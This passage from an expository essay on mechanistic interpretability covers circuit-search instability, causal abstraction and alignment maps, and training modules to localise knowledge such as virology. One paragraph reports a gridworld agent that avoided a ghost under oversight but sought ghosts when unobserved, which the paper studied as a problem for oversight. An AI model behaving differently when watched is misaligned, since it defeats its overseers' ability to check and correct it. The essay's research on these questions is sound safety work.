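Suppose the search can add one more edge, and two candidates have true effects of 0.50 and 0.48. If each estimate has a standard error of 0.05, the search picks the weaker edge about 39% of the time. With 100 times as much data, the standard error shrinks to 0.005, and the search almost never picks the weaker edge. But if both effects are exactly 0.50, the search picks each edge half the time, however much data the researcher collects.

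In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured how much circuits vary in practice, using GPT-2 and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on three standard tasks. For each, they drew 100 new data sets by resampling the original prompts with replacement, reran the whole circuit search with EAP-IG, and compared the resulting circuits by Jaccard index (the number of shared edges divided by the number of edges in either circuit). They also tried fresh data sets of the same general kind and paraphrased prompts.

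| What changed | Average Jaccard index | Shared edges, if both circuits have 100 | Average circuit error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampled prompts | 0.56 | 72 | 0.44 |
| Fresh data sets | 0.79 | 88 | 0.30 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 89 | 0.15 |

The rows are not quite comparable because the last one leaves out subject–verb agreement, whose prompts the team did not paraphrase. The Llama circuits had errors of around 0.75 on that task, so its omission probably accounts for some of the low error in the last row.

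Part of the variation comes from the model itself. When Méloux and colleagues computed the effect of each edge in GPT-2 exactly, its standard deviation across prompts was about half its mean. With EAP, a fast gradient-based approximation, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean. Averaging over 100 prompts divides these figures by 10, leaving an uncertainty of about 5% of the mean for the exact effects and 10% or more for the approximate ones. That is small for a strong edge, but enough to change the order of the many edges near the cut-off.

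Changing the search settings had a larger effect than changing the data. On a task where Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct has to name a year later than the one in the prompt, six of seven settings gave circuits with almost the same error, 0.19 or 0.20. But these circuits had between 10 and 28 edges, and the smallest shared only three edges with the largest. The data were the same each time, so resampling noise can't explain the differences. The circuits seem to explain the behaviour about equally well, though each disagrees with the model on about a fifth of the prompts.

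On indirect object identification, the same seven settings gave circuits that were wrong on 69% to 82% of prompts. Those circuits also differed a good deal, but they don't count as rival explanations because none of them explains much of the behaviour.

Méloux and colleagues caution that instability can arise from noise and approximation error as well as from several circuits fitting equally well. They tentatively suggest that researchers call a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamplings. That seems a sensible minimum for any circuit in an audit, but it tests whether the search is repeatable, so a search that always misses the same backup pathway could still get a perfect score.

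### Reducing the noise

If some of the variation is the tool's fault, a better tool should remove it. Wu and colleagues traced part of the problem to how EAP-IG weights its gradients. Let $\alpha$ run from 0 to 1 as the input moves from corrupted to clean, and let $a(\alpha)$ be the activation on an edge. EAP-IG multiplies the total change in the activation by the average gradient. Their method, CEAP, multiplies each small change by the gradient at that moment:

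$$\text{EAP-IG: } \big(a(1)-a(0)\big)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial M}{\partial a}\,d\alpha, \qquad \text{CEAP: } \int_0^1 \frac{\partial M}{\partial a}\,\frac{da}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha.$$

The difference can reverse a ranking. Suppose the output is the sum of two branches. The first has activation $a = \alpha^2$ and contributes $a^2$, and the second has activation $b = \alpha$ and contributes $0.8b$. Corrupting the first branch lowers the output by 1, and corrupting the second lowers it by 0.8. EAP-IG gives the first branch a score of $\int_0^1 2\alpha^2\,d\alpha = 0.67$ and the second a score of 0.8, so it wrongly ranks the second higher. CEAP gives scores of 1 and 0.8. Wu and colleagues prove that CEAP always ranks such branches correctly and that EAP-IG does not.

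They then drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and compared the resulting circuits, for four models and three tasks. CEAP's circuits overlapped about as much as EAP-IG's, and often more, with similar faithfulness. Some of the earlier instability was therefore fixable estimation error. A better estimate does not break exact ties, however. In the two-pathway network, CEAP gives each pathway a score of one half, just as EAP-IG does.

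### Interchangeable circuits in language models

Running two different circuits on each other's prompts can test whether they are equally good explanations. Bayat Makou and colleagues did this for a copying task. Each prompt contains, in order, five words, a target word, ten distractors and the first five words again, and the model should then produce the target. They varied only how common the words were in the training data, using four frequency bands and a mixed control. They ran three searches for each condition in each of five Pythia models, which produced 75 circuits.

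In the largest model, Pythia-1.4b, only 21% to 27% of the edges appeared in all three searches for the same band. But across the five models, a circuit's average accuracy on the test prompts from another search in its band was 99% to 102% of its accuracy on its own test prompts.

The circuits for different bands were mostly not specialised, although they appeared to be. For example, edges that the search had selected only for rare words also improved accuracy on other words, with 81% to 97% of the benefit carrying over, depending on the model. In all but the smallest model, the edges selected in at least three of the five conditions were enough to reach nearly the full circuit's accuracy. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the team trained small networks to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. They confirmed that six of these networks used different parts for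 the two rules, and found that the circuits for the two rules differed in both structure and function.

This is good, though limited, evidence that differences between circuits can be superficial in models far larger than the XOR network. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits found on rarer words reached 92% accuracy on more common words, but circuits found on more common words reached only 72% on rarer ones, so the two kinds of circuit are not fully interchangeable. The results also depend on replacing deleted edges with values from a corrupted prompt. When the team set those edges to zero instead, the circuits of the three largest models hardly worked.

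Corrupting any one of these circuits left the model with an accuracy of 0%, or at most one correct answer in 225, so the rest of the network had no second copy that could take over. The circuits are closer to a shared core with interchangeable parts around it than to duplicates in the sense of $A$ and $B$.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for circuits without a shared core. After finding one circuit in GPT-2, they searched again with a penalty on every edge they had already used. On indirect object identification, this produced one circuit with 1,158 edges and another with 1,289. Both preferred the right name on every prompt when all other edges were set to zero. They shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the distinct edges in the two circuits combined, while two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. As the team found more such circuits, up to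 20, the set of edges common to all of them kept shrinking. They also found a circuit with just three edges, and could exclude any one of those edges and still find another good circuit.

Chen and colleagues argue that the alternative circuits they found coexist in normal operation, unlike the backup heads that earlier researchers found in GPT-2, which are mostly inactive until someone removes the main heads.

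Their own figures complicate that claim. With the first circuit removed, the rest of the network chose the right name 46% of the time, no better than guessing between two names, even though it still contained 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges. If the two circuits worked in parallel, like $A$ and $B$, removing one should have left the other able to choose the right name. Either the 96 shared edges are crucial, or the roughly 30,000 other edges interfere with what remains of the second circuit. The search also rewarded circuits whose removal breaks the behaviour, which partly explains the failure.

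An optimiser that can switch 32,500 edges on or off might also assemble a subgraph that does the task in a way the intact model never does. Running the same search on a GPT-2 with random weights would show how much the optimiser can build without trained weights. The experiment still establishes that a perfect score and a small size don't single out one circuit in a real language model, but it is much less clear whether GPT-2 uses all of these circuits.

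Yavuz found separate groups of neurons that each redirected the model's answer in 13 of the 15 riddles where the model had only a modest preference for the right answer, and in 4 of the 13 where it had a strong one. Yavuz chose the cutoff between modest and strong after seeing some of the data. The neurons' effects roughly add up, so a weaker preference takes fewer neurons to overturn. This may explain part of the pattern, because smaller groups make it easier to find two separate ones among the 12 neurons Yavuz tested.

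The size of a circuit's units also affects how consistent and task-specific it is. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits made of attention heads and feedforward blocks with circuits made of single neurons, across six tasks and five models. The circuits of large components were very consistent, but removing a task's own circuit damaged that task about as much as removing a different task's circuit did. Circuits of neurons were more specific to their task but far less consistent. A circuit may therefore reappear in every search because it consists of general-purpose parts that nearly every task needs. If an auditor found such a circuit for refusals and confirmed that removing it stopped them, the removal might also have stopped the model from doing most other things.

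### One task, several ways of asking

Two circuits for the same task can also differ because the model handles different prompts differently, in which case both may be correct. Wu and colleagues found a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts for a single task, written from several templates. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2, the templates fell into two groups, with circuits overlapping substantially within each group and hardly at all between them. Circuits depended similarly on the template in the other tasks and in Pythia-160M.

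The Jaccard index of 0.80 that Méloux and colleagues report for paraphrased prompts does not necessarily contradict this. They left out subject–verb agreement, where Wu and colleagues show the sharpest split. They also compared circuits averaged over whole data sets, while Wu and colleagues compared circuits for single prompts. Averaging can hide a split if each data set contains a similar mix of prompts.

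Wu and colleagues conclude that finding one comprehensive circuit for a task may be impossible because people can phrase a task in endless ways. In one case, they patched a circuit from one prompt into another to encourage plural verbs, but the model favoured singular verbs instead. This is a problem for anyone who wants to control refusals by editing "the refusal circuit", because an attacker can choose the phrasing.

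Still, most of their evidence is about overlap, and the copying experiments show that circuits with low overlap can be interchangeable. A more direct test would be to run each template's circuit on the other templates' prompts. If the circuits fail to transfer, the remedy is to make narrower claims, such as "this circuit produces refusals to direct questions", and to test each new phrasing.

### Looking for criteria that leave one circuit

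The evidence so far gives little reason to expect that sparser networks have fewer alternative circuits. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* found only a weak link between uniqueness and training methods that encourage sparsity, such as a penalty on the size of the weights. Wu and colleagues examined language models that other researchers had trained to have few non-zero weights. The circuits for different templates overlapped more in the sparser models, but the overlap between circuits for unrelated tasks rose by a comparable amount, so the models may have been reusing the same few parts for everything.

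Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't reliably narrow the candidates to one either, as the tie between $A$ and $B$ shows. Even the three-edge circuit in GPT-2, which is about as small as a circuit can be, has substitutes.

Richer interventions are better at distinguishing candidate circuits. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, a blog post about another small XOR network, treats a candidate circuit as one component and everything else as its environment. Overwriting the values inside the circuit left several candidates tied for the best score. Overwriting the values outside it, to see what the environment could do by itself and whether the circuit depended on it, left one set of neurons with the highest score. This fits the two-pathway network, where checking what the rest of the network can still do exposes the second copy. But the highest-scoring neurons can be wired together in several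 ways that all scored the same, so the tests identified the neurons involved but not the connections between them.

For large models, an option that takes less compute is to repeat the search and combine the results. Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest keeping the edges that most searches select, which raised accuracy by about five percentage points in their experiments. This works well against noise but handles duplicate pathways poorly. If ACDC visits $A$ and $B$ in random order, each search keeps exactly one of them, so a majority vote over three searches also keeps exactly one. Keeping every edge that any search selects will usually recover both pathways, along with a good deal of noise. For an auditor who wants to be sure a behaviour is switched off, this longer list is the safer starting point, provided the auditor then checks how much else stops working when all of its edges are removed.

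## Matching a network to a proposed algorithm

An analyst can start from a proposed algorithm, as Méloux and colleagues did with their small logic networks, instead of searching for a circuit. To explain refusals, the analyst might propose that the model first classifies a request as harmful or harmless, and that this classification then determines whether it answers or refuses. An auditor who found the classification inside the network could monitor or change it.

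Causal abstraction is the theory of when a network matches a proposed algorithm. Roughly, the two match if changing a step of the algorithm always has the same effect on the answer as changing the corresponding part of the network.

### One interchange, step by step

One way psychologists test abstract reasoning is to show someone two pairs of symbols and ask whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the symbols match in both pairs or in neither. The answer is yes for AABB and ABCD, and no for AABC. A natural algorithm has two intermediate variables. $B_1$ is 1 if the first pair matches and 0 otherwise, $B_2$ is defined the same way for the second pair, and the answer is yes if $B_1 = B_2$.

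Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give a small network that does this for symbols coded as 0 and 1. Its first hidden layer has four units:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1),\quad h_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_3-x_4),\quad h_4 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_4-x_3).$$

The sum $a = h_1+h_2$ is 0 if the first pair matches and 1 if it doesn't, and $b = h_3+h_4$ has the same values for the second pair. The later layers compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(|a-b| - 0.99(a+b))$, which is 0 when $a=b$ (yes) and 0.01 otherwise (no).

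In the proposed assignment, units 1 and 2 hold $B_1$, and units 3 and 4 hold $B_2$. We can test this assignment with 0011 as the base input and 1001 as the source input. The answer for both inputs is yes.

1. Run the algorithm on the base, but give $B_1$ the value it has on the source, which is 0. $B_2$ is still 1, so the answer becomes no.
2. Run the network on the source and record units 1 and 2, which are $(1,0)$. Insert them into the run on the base. The layer now holds $(1,0,0,0)$, so $a=1$ and $b=0$, and the output is 0.01, or no.
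3. Compare the two answers. They agree.

Neither input produces a "no" by itself, so the network could not have passed by repeating the source's answer.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such trials in which the network and the algorithm agree. In this example it is 100% over all pairs of inputs. If the analyst had assigned $B_1$ to unit 1 alone, the accuracy would be 11/16, or 69%, because unit 1 is 0 whenever $x_1$ is smaller than $x_2$ and so misses half the mismatches.

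Trained networks are seldom this tidy. Geiger and colleagues report that earlier work on a network trained for the same task could not match the algorithm to groups of neurons, but could once the analysts had rotated the layer's coordinates. Analysts therefore use an alignment map $\phi$, an invertible function that turns a layer's activations into new coordinates, and assign the algorithm's variables to those. An interchange translates both runs into the new coordinates, swaps the ones assigned to $B_1$, and translates back:

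$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(\phi_{B_1}(h_{\text{source}}),\ \phi_{\text{rest}}(h_{\text{base}})\big).$$

The usual way to find $\phi$ is distributed alignment search (DAS). It adjusts $\phi$ by gradient descent until the network's answers after interchanges match the algorithm's, then measures accuracy on new pairs of inputs. The score therefore depends partly on the network and partly on $\phi$, which was trained to produce these matches.

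### When the map does the work

Geiger and colleagues describe a second circuit for the task. One node, $D_1$, computes whether the first pair matches, but nothing else in the circuit uses the result. Another, $D_2$, computes the final answer directly from all four inputs and is the circuit's output. Most people would not say that this circuit gets its answer by comparing $B_1$ with $B_2$.

Yet an invertible map gives it a perfect score. Let $B_1$ be $D_1$, and let $B_2$ be 1 if $D_1 = D_2$ and 0 otherwise. On the base 0011, both nodes are 1, so $B_1=1$ and $B_2=1$. Copying in $B_1=0$ from the source 1001 leaves $B_2$ at 1, so $\phi^{-1}$ sets $D_1$ to 0 and $D_2$ to match. The circuit then outputs no, as the algorithm predicts, but it is only passing on the result of a comparison made in $\phi^{-1}$.

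A linear map can't do this, because the change that an interchange makes would depend only on the difference between the source and base activations. The algorithm requires $D_2$ to fall when the base has $(D_1,D_2)=(1,1)$ and the source has $(0,1)$, but to rise when the base has $(1,0)$ and the source has $(0,0)$. The difference is the same in both cases, so a linear map would have to change $D_2$ by the same amount in both.

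### Any algorithm, any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that a map of this sort is nearly always available. For any algorithm that solves a task and any network that meets five assumptions, some alignment map makes the two agree on every input and after every interchange. The assumptions are:

- the possible inputs can be listed one after another, as all finite texts can;
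- no two inputs produce the same activations in any layer;
- in every layer, each possible answer has some activation vector that makes the network give it;
- the network is big enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron left over in each layer;
- the network solves the task when nobody intervenes.

These are mild conditions for a language model. Sutter and colleagues prove that a Transformer with random weights meets the second condition with probability 1, if one ignores rounding.

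The proof builds the map layer by layer. In the layer that is to hold $B_1$, only countably many activation vectors can arise, and there are uncountably many real numbers, so $\phi$ can give each vector a code that differs from every other code in every coordinate. Any one coordinate then identifies the input, and so determines the value of $B_1$ and everything else that depends on the input.

An interchange combines one coordinate of the source's code with the remaining coordinates of the base's. If the source and base activation vectors differ, the combination is not the code of any vector that arises normally, so the proof can choose where $\phi^{-1}$ sends it. The two parts determine what the algorithm would output, and $\phi^{-1}$ is defined to send the combination to an unused activation vector that makes the network produce that output. The third assumption guarantees one such vector,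 and because networks are continuous, there are uncountably many more near it, enough to give each combination a different one.

In effect, the map contains a lookup table for the algorithm. It works with any network that keeps a complete record of the input and can give any answer. These requirements are weak, so a match of this kind is no evidence about how the network reaches its answers. But the theorem establishes only that the map exists, not that training would find it or that a map trained on some inputs would work on others.

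### Perfect scores from untrained networks

Sutter and colleagues tested whether such maps can be learned in practice. They began with a network with three hidden layers, trained on a version of the equality task. With linear maps, the network matched the two-variable algorithm much worse in the third layer than in the earlier ones, which an analyst might take as evidence about where the comparisons happen. With a flexible non-linear map, accuracy was close to perfect in all three layers, which removed that evidence. The most complex maps scored above 80% on a network with random weights.

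The second set of experiments used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, on the indirect-object task from the circuit studies. The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA ("Mary and John … John gave" is ABBA), and uses it to pick the answer. With a flexible map, the algorithm aligned with models of every size at 100% accuracy before any training. The two smallest models never learn the task, yet the algorithm still aligned with them after full training, though less accurately.

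A network can match an algorithm for a task it can't do, despite the theorem's fifth assumption, because that assumption covers runs without an intervention and these experiments scored only runs with an interchange. After an interchange, $\phi^{-1}$ determines the activations, so it can produce the right answer whatever the network would have output on its own.

The team then followed the largest model through training. The model began to learn the task at around step 3,000, but an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly at every checkpoint, including the first. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect score only as training went on, and linear maps came close only in the fully trained model, roughly in step with the model's own accuracy. The complexity of the map needed for a good match therefore seems more informative than the score itself.

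Two further results limit what can be concluded from the 100%. The main experiment tested the map on new sentences, but these reused names from training. When the team used different names for training and testing the map, even complex maps failed on the random network. On the trained network, the flexible map was still perfect and the linear one still did fairly well. This is only one model and one task, but I expect any auditor would want that control, since it distinguished the trained network from the random one.

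The other result concerns a third algorithm for the equality task, which copies the first symbol and does all the comparing in one later step. Every kind of map scored about 50% on it, no better than guessing. The flexible map could fit 1,000 training examples with over 99% accuracy, but it reached no more than 55% on 1.28 million. The theorem guarantees that a lookup table giving a perfect match exists, but the table was too big for the map to learn.

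### Which maps should count

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and keep the permissive definition, under which a network implements an algorithm if some admissible map makes the two match. They hold that someone could, in principle, use even a contrived map to control the network's answers. But they argue that not every such match is explanatory. People usually want an explanation to help them predict what a system will do with untried inputs or after more training.

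Suppose a child has learned the equality task with shapes and faces. If the child really compares the results of the two comparisons, the same skill should work for arrows pointing up or down, as long as the child can tell them apart. A network should generalise in the same way if $B_1$ corresponds to something the network itself uses. If $B_1$ exists only through an elaborate map, there is little reason to expect such generalisation. The experiment with new names tests this. Geiger and colleagues also point out that Sutter and colleagues had trouble learning the maps, but this happened mainly with the algorithm that copies the first symbol.

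Many researchers avoid the problem by allowing only linear maps. The theorem then no longer applies, but the restriction needs its own justification. One argument is that a network's next layer usually begins with a linear operation, so information that a linear map can extract is also easy for the network to use. Another is that researchers have found linear directions for sentiment, truthfulness, syntax and much else. This evidence is partly circular, because a method that searches only for linear structure will not find any other kind.

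There are also known exceptions, such as small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences, which store them in a plainly non-linear way. Geiger and colleagues knew of no case in which a pretrained large language model holds a causal variable non-linearly, but Sutter and colleagues cite work in which language models place numbers on a helix and days of the week on a circle. Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear maps for the indirect-object task because the linear score tracked the model's own performance, but they admit that they can't formalize this intuition. Their linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so a linear map may learn part of the task too.

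### Dormant pathways and borrowed directions

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov et al., 2023) shows another way a linear map can mislead, using a network with three hidden units, $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_3$. Given an input $x$, units 1 and 3 both equal $x$, and unit 2 is always 0. The output is $2h_2 + h_3$, so unit 1 has no connection to the output, unit 2 is dormant, and in normal use the output depends only on unit 3.

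Now the analyst patches along the direction halfway between units 1 and 2. With a base of $x=1$ and a source of $x=5$, the activations are $(1,0,1)$ and $(5,0,5)$. The difference is $(4,0,4)$, and its component along the chosen direction is $(2,2,0)$. Adding this to the base gives $(3,2,1)$, and the output is $2\times2+1 = 5$, the same as patching unit 3 would give. The signal came from the disconnected unit and reached the output through the dormant one. Ablation is misleading here too. Removing this direction from the activations brings the output to 0, although deleting units 1 and 2 would not change the output.

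Makelov and colleagues suggest removing the disconnected part of the direction and patching along what remains. In the example, only unit 2 remains, and it is 0 in both runs, so the effect vanishes. If an effect survives, that is evidence against an illusion. They also recommend checking how much the remaining part varies on ordinary inputs.

Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in 2024. (Atticus Geiger is an author of both papers.) According to Sutter and colleagues' summary, the reply attributes the illusions to particular ways of evaluating a patch and argues that what counts as an illusion depends on how one defines causality. If an explanation is meant to predict and control what the network does under intervention, the patch succeeds, because the output does become 5.

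Both sides seem right about different claims. An auditor can use the direction to steer the network, but not to identify where the behaviour comes from. It would be badly wrong to conclude that pruning units 1 and 2 removes the behaviour.

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem that doesn't require a dormant pathway. A language model might have a direction $n$ that makes the next verb plural when positive and singular when negative. Adding a neuron $g$ that is $-1$ for "man" and $+1$ for "woman" and has no outgoing connections doesn't change the model's behavior, and gender has no influence on the verb.

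A linear map can make a network appear to match an algorithm it does not implement. Suppose direction $g$ only distinguishes inputs, direction $n$ only steers outputs, and the map's new coordinates are $g$ and $n-g$. For "the man next to the counter", let $g=-1$ and $n=-1$, so $n-g=0$. Copying $g=1$ from a sentence about a woman while holding $n-g$ at 0 raises $n$ to 1, and the model continues with "are" instead of "is". Changing $g$ affects the output only because the map ties it to $n$. The team calls the result a parasite feature, and used DAS with a restricted class of linear maps to find such features in pretrained models for both grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. A high score is therefore not trustworthy just because the map is linear.

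Comparing a learned direction's effect with the effect of copying the whole activation vector can catch some of these cases. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, note that the direction often changes a model's output more. On the CausalGym benchmark, the typical DAS score was two to three times that of a whole-vector copy. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so a part can exceed the whole only if the rest has the opposite effect. A larger effect is therefore not necessarily a sign of precision. In the three-unit network, copying units 1 and 2 in full has no effect, because the halfway direction raises the output by 4 and the direction perpendicular to it lowers the output by 4.

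Most of the excess came from the training objective. DAS normally rewards larger effects, so it favors directions whose effect the complement opposes. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained it to match the effect of copying the whole vector, most of the excess disappeared. An auditor who sees a strong learned effect should compare it with the effect of copying the whole vector at the same place.

### Comparing two models without naming the algorithm

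All of these methods require someone to propose an algorithm first, which is hard for anything as complicated as ordinary conversation. Sun and Toneva's *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* addresses the narrower question of whether two models use the same algorithm, whatever it is. If they do, an analyst could study a small model and apply the findings to a large one.

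The paper treats two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To approximate this, the method makes variants of each model by altering components that play no part in the behaviour. It then checks whether a model's internal representations are closer to those of its own variant than to those of the other model, where "close" means that a linear transformation of one predicts the other well. Each round makes this comparison once from each model's side. If $s$ is the number of times in $n$ rounds that the model's own variant was at least as close, the score, called congruity, is

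$$1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|.$$

If the models share an algorithm, each comparison should be equally likely to go either way, so $s$ is about $n$ and congruity is near 1. If a model's own variant always wins, $s = 2n$ and congruity is 0.

Sun and Toneva first tested this on networks whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six algorithms that check whether a list of ten numbers is a permutation of 1 to 10, four based on sorting and two on counting, and built 100 networks for each. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting, so it also reflected broad similarities between algorithms.

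They then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on the indirect-object task, for which earlier researchers had found a different circuit in each family. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them, although a few pairs from different families scored higher than expected. This agrees with the earlier findings, but the families also differ in training data and architecture, which could make their representations differ even if they used the same algorithm. The permutation test is less open to this objection because its variants had different architectures.

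The paper also proves bounds that connect representations with interpretations. Simplified, they are

$$\frac{d_{\text{repr}} - s_1}{L+1} \;\le\; d_{\text{interp}} \;\le\; d_{\text{repr}} + \kappa_1 + \kappa_2 + s_2.$$

Here $d_{\text{repr}}$ is the distance between the two models' representations and $d_{\text{interp}}$ is the distance between the sets of networks that implement each interpretation. $L$ measures how sharply representations respond to changes in the circuit, $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ measure how much the implementations of each interpretation can differ from one another, and $s_1$ and $s_2$ collect approximation errors. If the analyst allows every possible alignment map, almost any network implements almost any interpretation, so $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ become very large and the upper bound becomes uninformative. The method does not require the analyst to name the algorithm,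 but it still depends on which maps the analyst allows.

It also depends on knowing which components are safe to alter. For the language models, Sun and Toneva relied on published circuits. If one of those circuits omits a working backup pathway, they would alter part of the mechanism itself. A high congruity score can justify applying an interpretation of a small model to a large one, but any mistake in that interpretation would carry over too.

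## Training networks so that modules have assigned jobs

All the methods so far are ways to work out what each module does after the network has been trained. A developer can also choose the modules' jobs first and train the network to follow them. For example, they might add a small module to every layer, label these modules "virology" and train them on every virology text. Because the developer has recorded which modules have the label, two auditors can't disagree about where it belongs. The virology modules also stay in the same place when the network is retrained with a new seed.

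Assigning a job to a module fixes the module's name, but part of the job can still end up elsewhere in the network, which is called leakage. The rest of the network processes the same texts and may learn virology from them, just as the shared path did the experts' work in the earlier counterexample. To test for leakage, the developer still has to intervene by removing the module or forcing it to run, then measure the effect on the module's own job and on everything else. When the aim is to remove knowledge, the best comparison is a network trained without the relevant data, because general knowledge alone lets a network predict virology text to some extent.

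### Training on interchanges

Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced interchange intervention training in 2022. The developer starts with an algorithm, reserves some neurons for each of its variables, and then trains the network on interchanges as well as ordinary examples. If the neurons $h_V$ are reserved for variable $V$, the extra loss for a base input $b$ and a source input $s$ is

$$\ell\big(N_{h_V \leftarrow h_V(s)}(b),\; A_{V \leftarrow V(s)}(b)\big).$$

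Here $N$ is the network's answer after copying in the neurons' values from the source, $A$ is the algorithm's answer after the matching change, and $\ell$ penalises any difference. In the earlier equality example, $\ell$ penalises a network that still answers yes after the interchange.

The training succeeds if interchange accuracy is high on new pairs of inputs. Nobody has to fit an alignment map afterwards, so a high score can't be due to a flexible map. Geiger and colleagues tested the method on image, navigation and language-inference tasks, and it did better than the training methods they compared it with.

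A network can pass this test while nodes with no assigned role still affect its output. Suppose nodes $A$, $B$ and $C$ each copy the input $X$, the output is $A+B-C$, and the developer has reserved $A$ for the algorithm's only variable. Replacing $A$'s value with its value from another input always gives the right answer because $B$ and $C$ cancel. But if $X=1$, setting $C$ to 0 raises the output from 1 to 2. In 2024, Rohan Gupta and colleagues proposed a stricter version of the method that also trains the network so that nodes with no assigned role do not affect the output.

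Training can also assign a job to a larger unit than the developer wanted. Wang and colleagues trained networks to respond correctly to forced routes, which gave a job to the whole route but not to each expert along it.

### Controlling which weights learn from which data

Nobody has an algorithm for virology, but a developer can label virology texts. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, use such labels to control where a network learns. Ordinary training sends an error signal, the gradient, back from the output to every weight. Gradient routing blocks it in chosen places. For activations $a$ and a mask $m$ of zeros and ones, each layer passes on

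$$a' = m \odot a + (1-m)\odot \mathrm{stop}(a),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry and $\mathrm{stop}$ keeps the value but blocks the gradient. The result always equals $a$, so the mask doesn't change the prediction. It only changes which weights learn from the error.

In one experiment, researchers trained a model with 303 million parameters. Whenever the next word was "California", they let the gradient flow through only one coordinate of the residual stream in 13 of the model's 20 layers. That coordinate became closely associated with "California", but also with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", for which they had not restricted the gradient. A module can therefore take on more than its assigned job.

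Cloud and colleagues call this spread "absorption", and it is useful when labels are incomplete. They trained a small model on children's stories and tried to remove its knowledge of stories that mention forests or trees. When only some of those stories had labels, routing the labelled ones to extra neurons and then deleting those neurons removed more of the knowledge than leaving the labelled stories out of training. This is probably because the extra neurons also run on unlabelled forest stories and reduce the error there, which leaves less for other weights to learn.

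An older design called DEMix lacks this advantage because it gives each kind of text its own expert and runs only that expert. The general expert processed the unlabelled forest stories and learned from them, so the forest expert could not absorb what the labels missed. Deleting the forest expert improved the model's predictions of forest stories. Stricter separation during training therefore produced more leakage here.

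The largest test, on a model with 0.7 billion parameters, gave less clear results. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words such as "virus" and "vaccine" to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on a collection of texts about hazardous biology but by 1.94 on general web text, so deletion alone was not selective. The team then trained the model briefly on general text to repair it, and then on two of the biology texts to see how easily the knowledge came back. Afterwards, the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on biology and 0.03 above it on general text. This is evidence of some localisation, but it depends on the repair step.

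Cloud and colleagues also used routing to control an agent's behaviour. In a five-by-five grid, the agent was supposed to reach a diamond and avoid a ghost. The trainers could tell which one it had reached only in some episodes, and the agent could see in advance which episodes those were. With ordinary rewards, it learned to avoid the ghost under oversight and to seek out nearby ghosts otherwise. Cloud and colleagues instead sent the updates from labelled episodes to a "diamond" expert or a "ghost" expert, then ran the diamond expert alone. With 5% oversight, this did about as well as the other methods did with six times as much. This is a toy problem, and the approach works only if the agent can still act coherently with one expert removed.

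### Measuring leakage

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) measure leakage in *Beyond Data Filtering*. They reserve one attention head and 64 feedforward neurons in each layer for the material they want to remove. Text labelled as containing that material updates only the reserved weights. When training on text labelled as safe, they set those weights to zero so that the network learns to work without them. Unlabelled text updates all the weights.

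To measure leakage, they trained a model on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the material to remove, and left 20% of the Spanish text unlabelled. After deleting the reserved weights, they asked how much Spanish an ordinary model would have to read to predict Spanish equally well. The answer was 965,000 tokens, while the routed model had seen 144 million unlabelled ones:

$$\text{leakage} = \frac{965{,}000}{144{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.007.$$

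Filtering has a leakage of 1 by definition, because an ordinary model learns fully from whatever the filter misses. In models with 64 million parameters, leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40% of the Spanish data unlabelled, and it was higher in smaller models.

These figures may be somewhat too low because deleting weights can make a model assign extremely low probabilities to Spanish words, which raises the loss without removing much knowledge. The team corrected for this in the main results but not in the leakage measurements.

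Low leakage should also make removed knowledge hard to restore. The team removed biology knowledge from a model trained on Wikipedia, then tried to restore it through further training, counting the tokens needed to match a model that still had that knowledge.

| How the team removed biology | Tokens needed to restore it |
|---|---|
| Unlearning applied after training | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million |
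| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and earth science | 92 million |
| Deleting the reserved weights | 92 million |

The last figure partly reflects a slightly weaker model. Shilov and colleagues repeated the comparison with a biology-filtered model whose training they had stopped early to make it equally weak on other subjects. The two relearning curves then converged in the later stages.

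### Several removable modules in one model

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to several subjects at once, so that a developer could give a vetted laboratory a model with virology knowledge and everyone else the same model without it. Its method, GRAM, adds one small module per restricted subject to each layer. Virology text always updates the virology module, and it also updates the rest of the network with a set probability, which was one half in the main experiment. The method deliberately lets some virology knowledge leak into the rest of the network because this makes the complete model better at virology.

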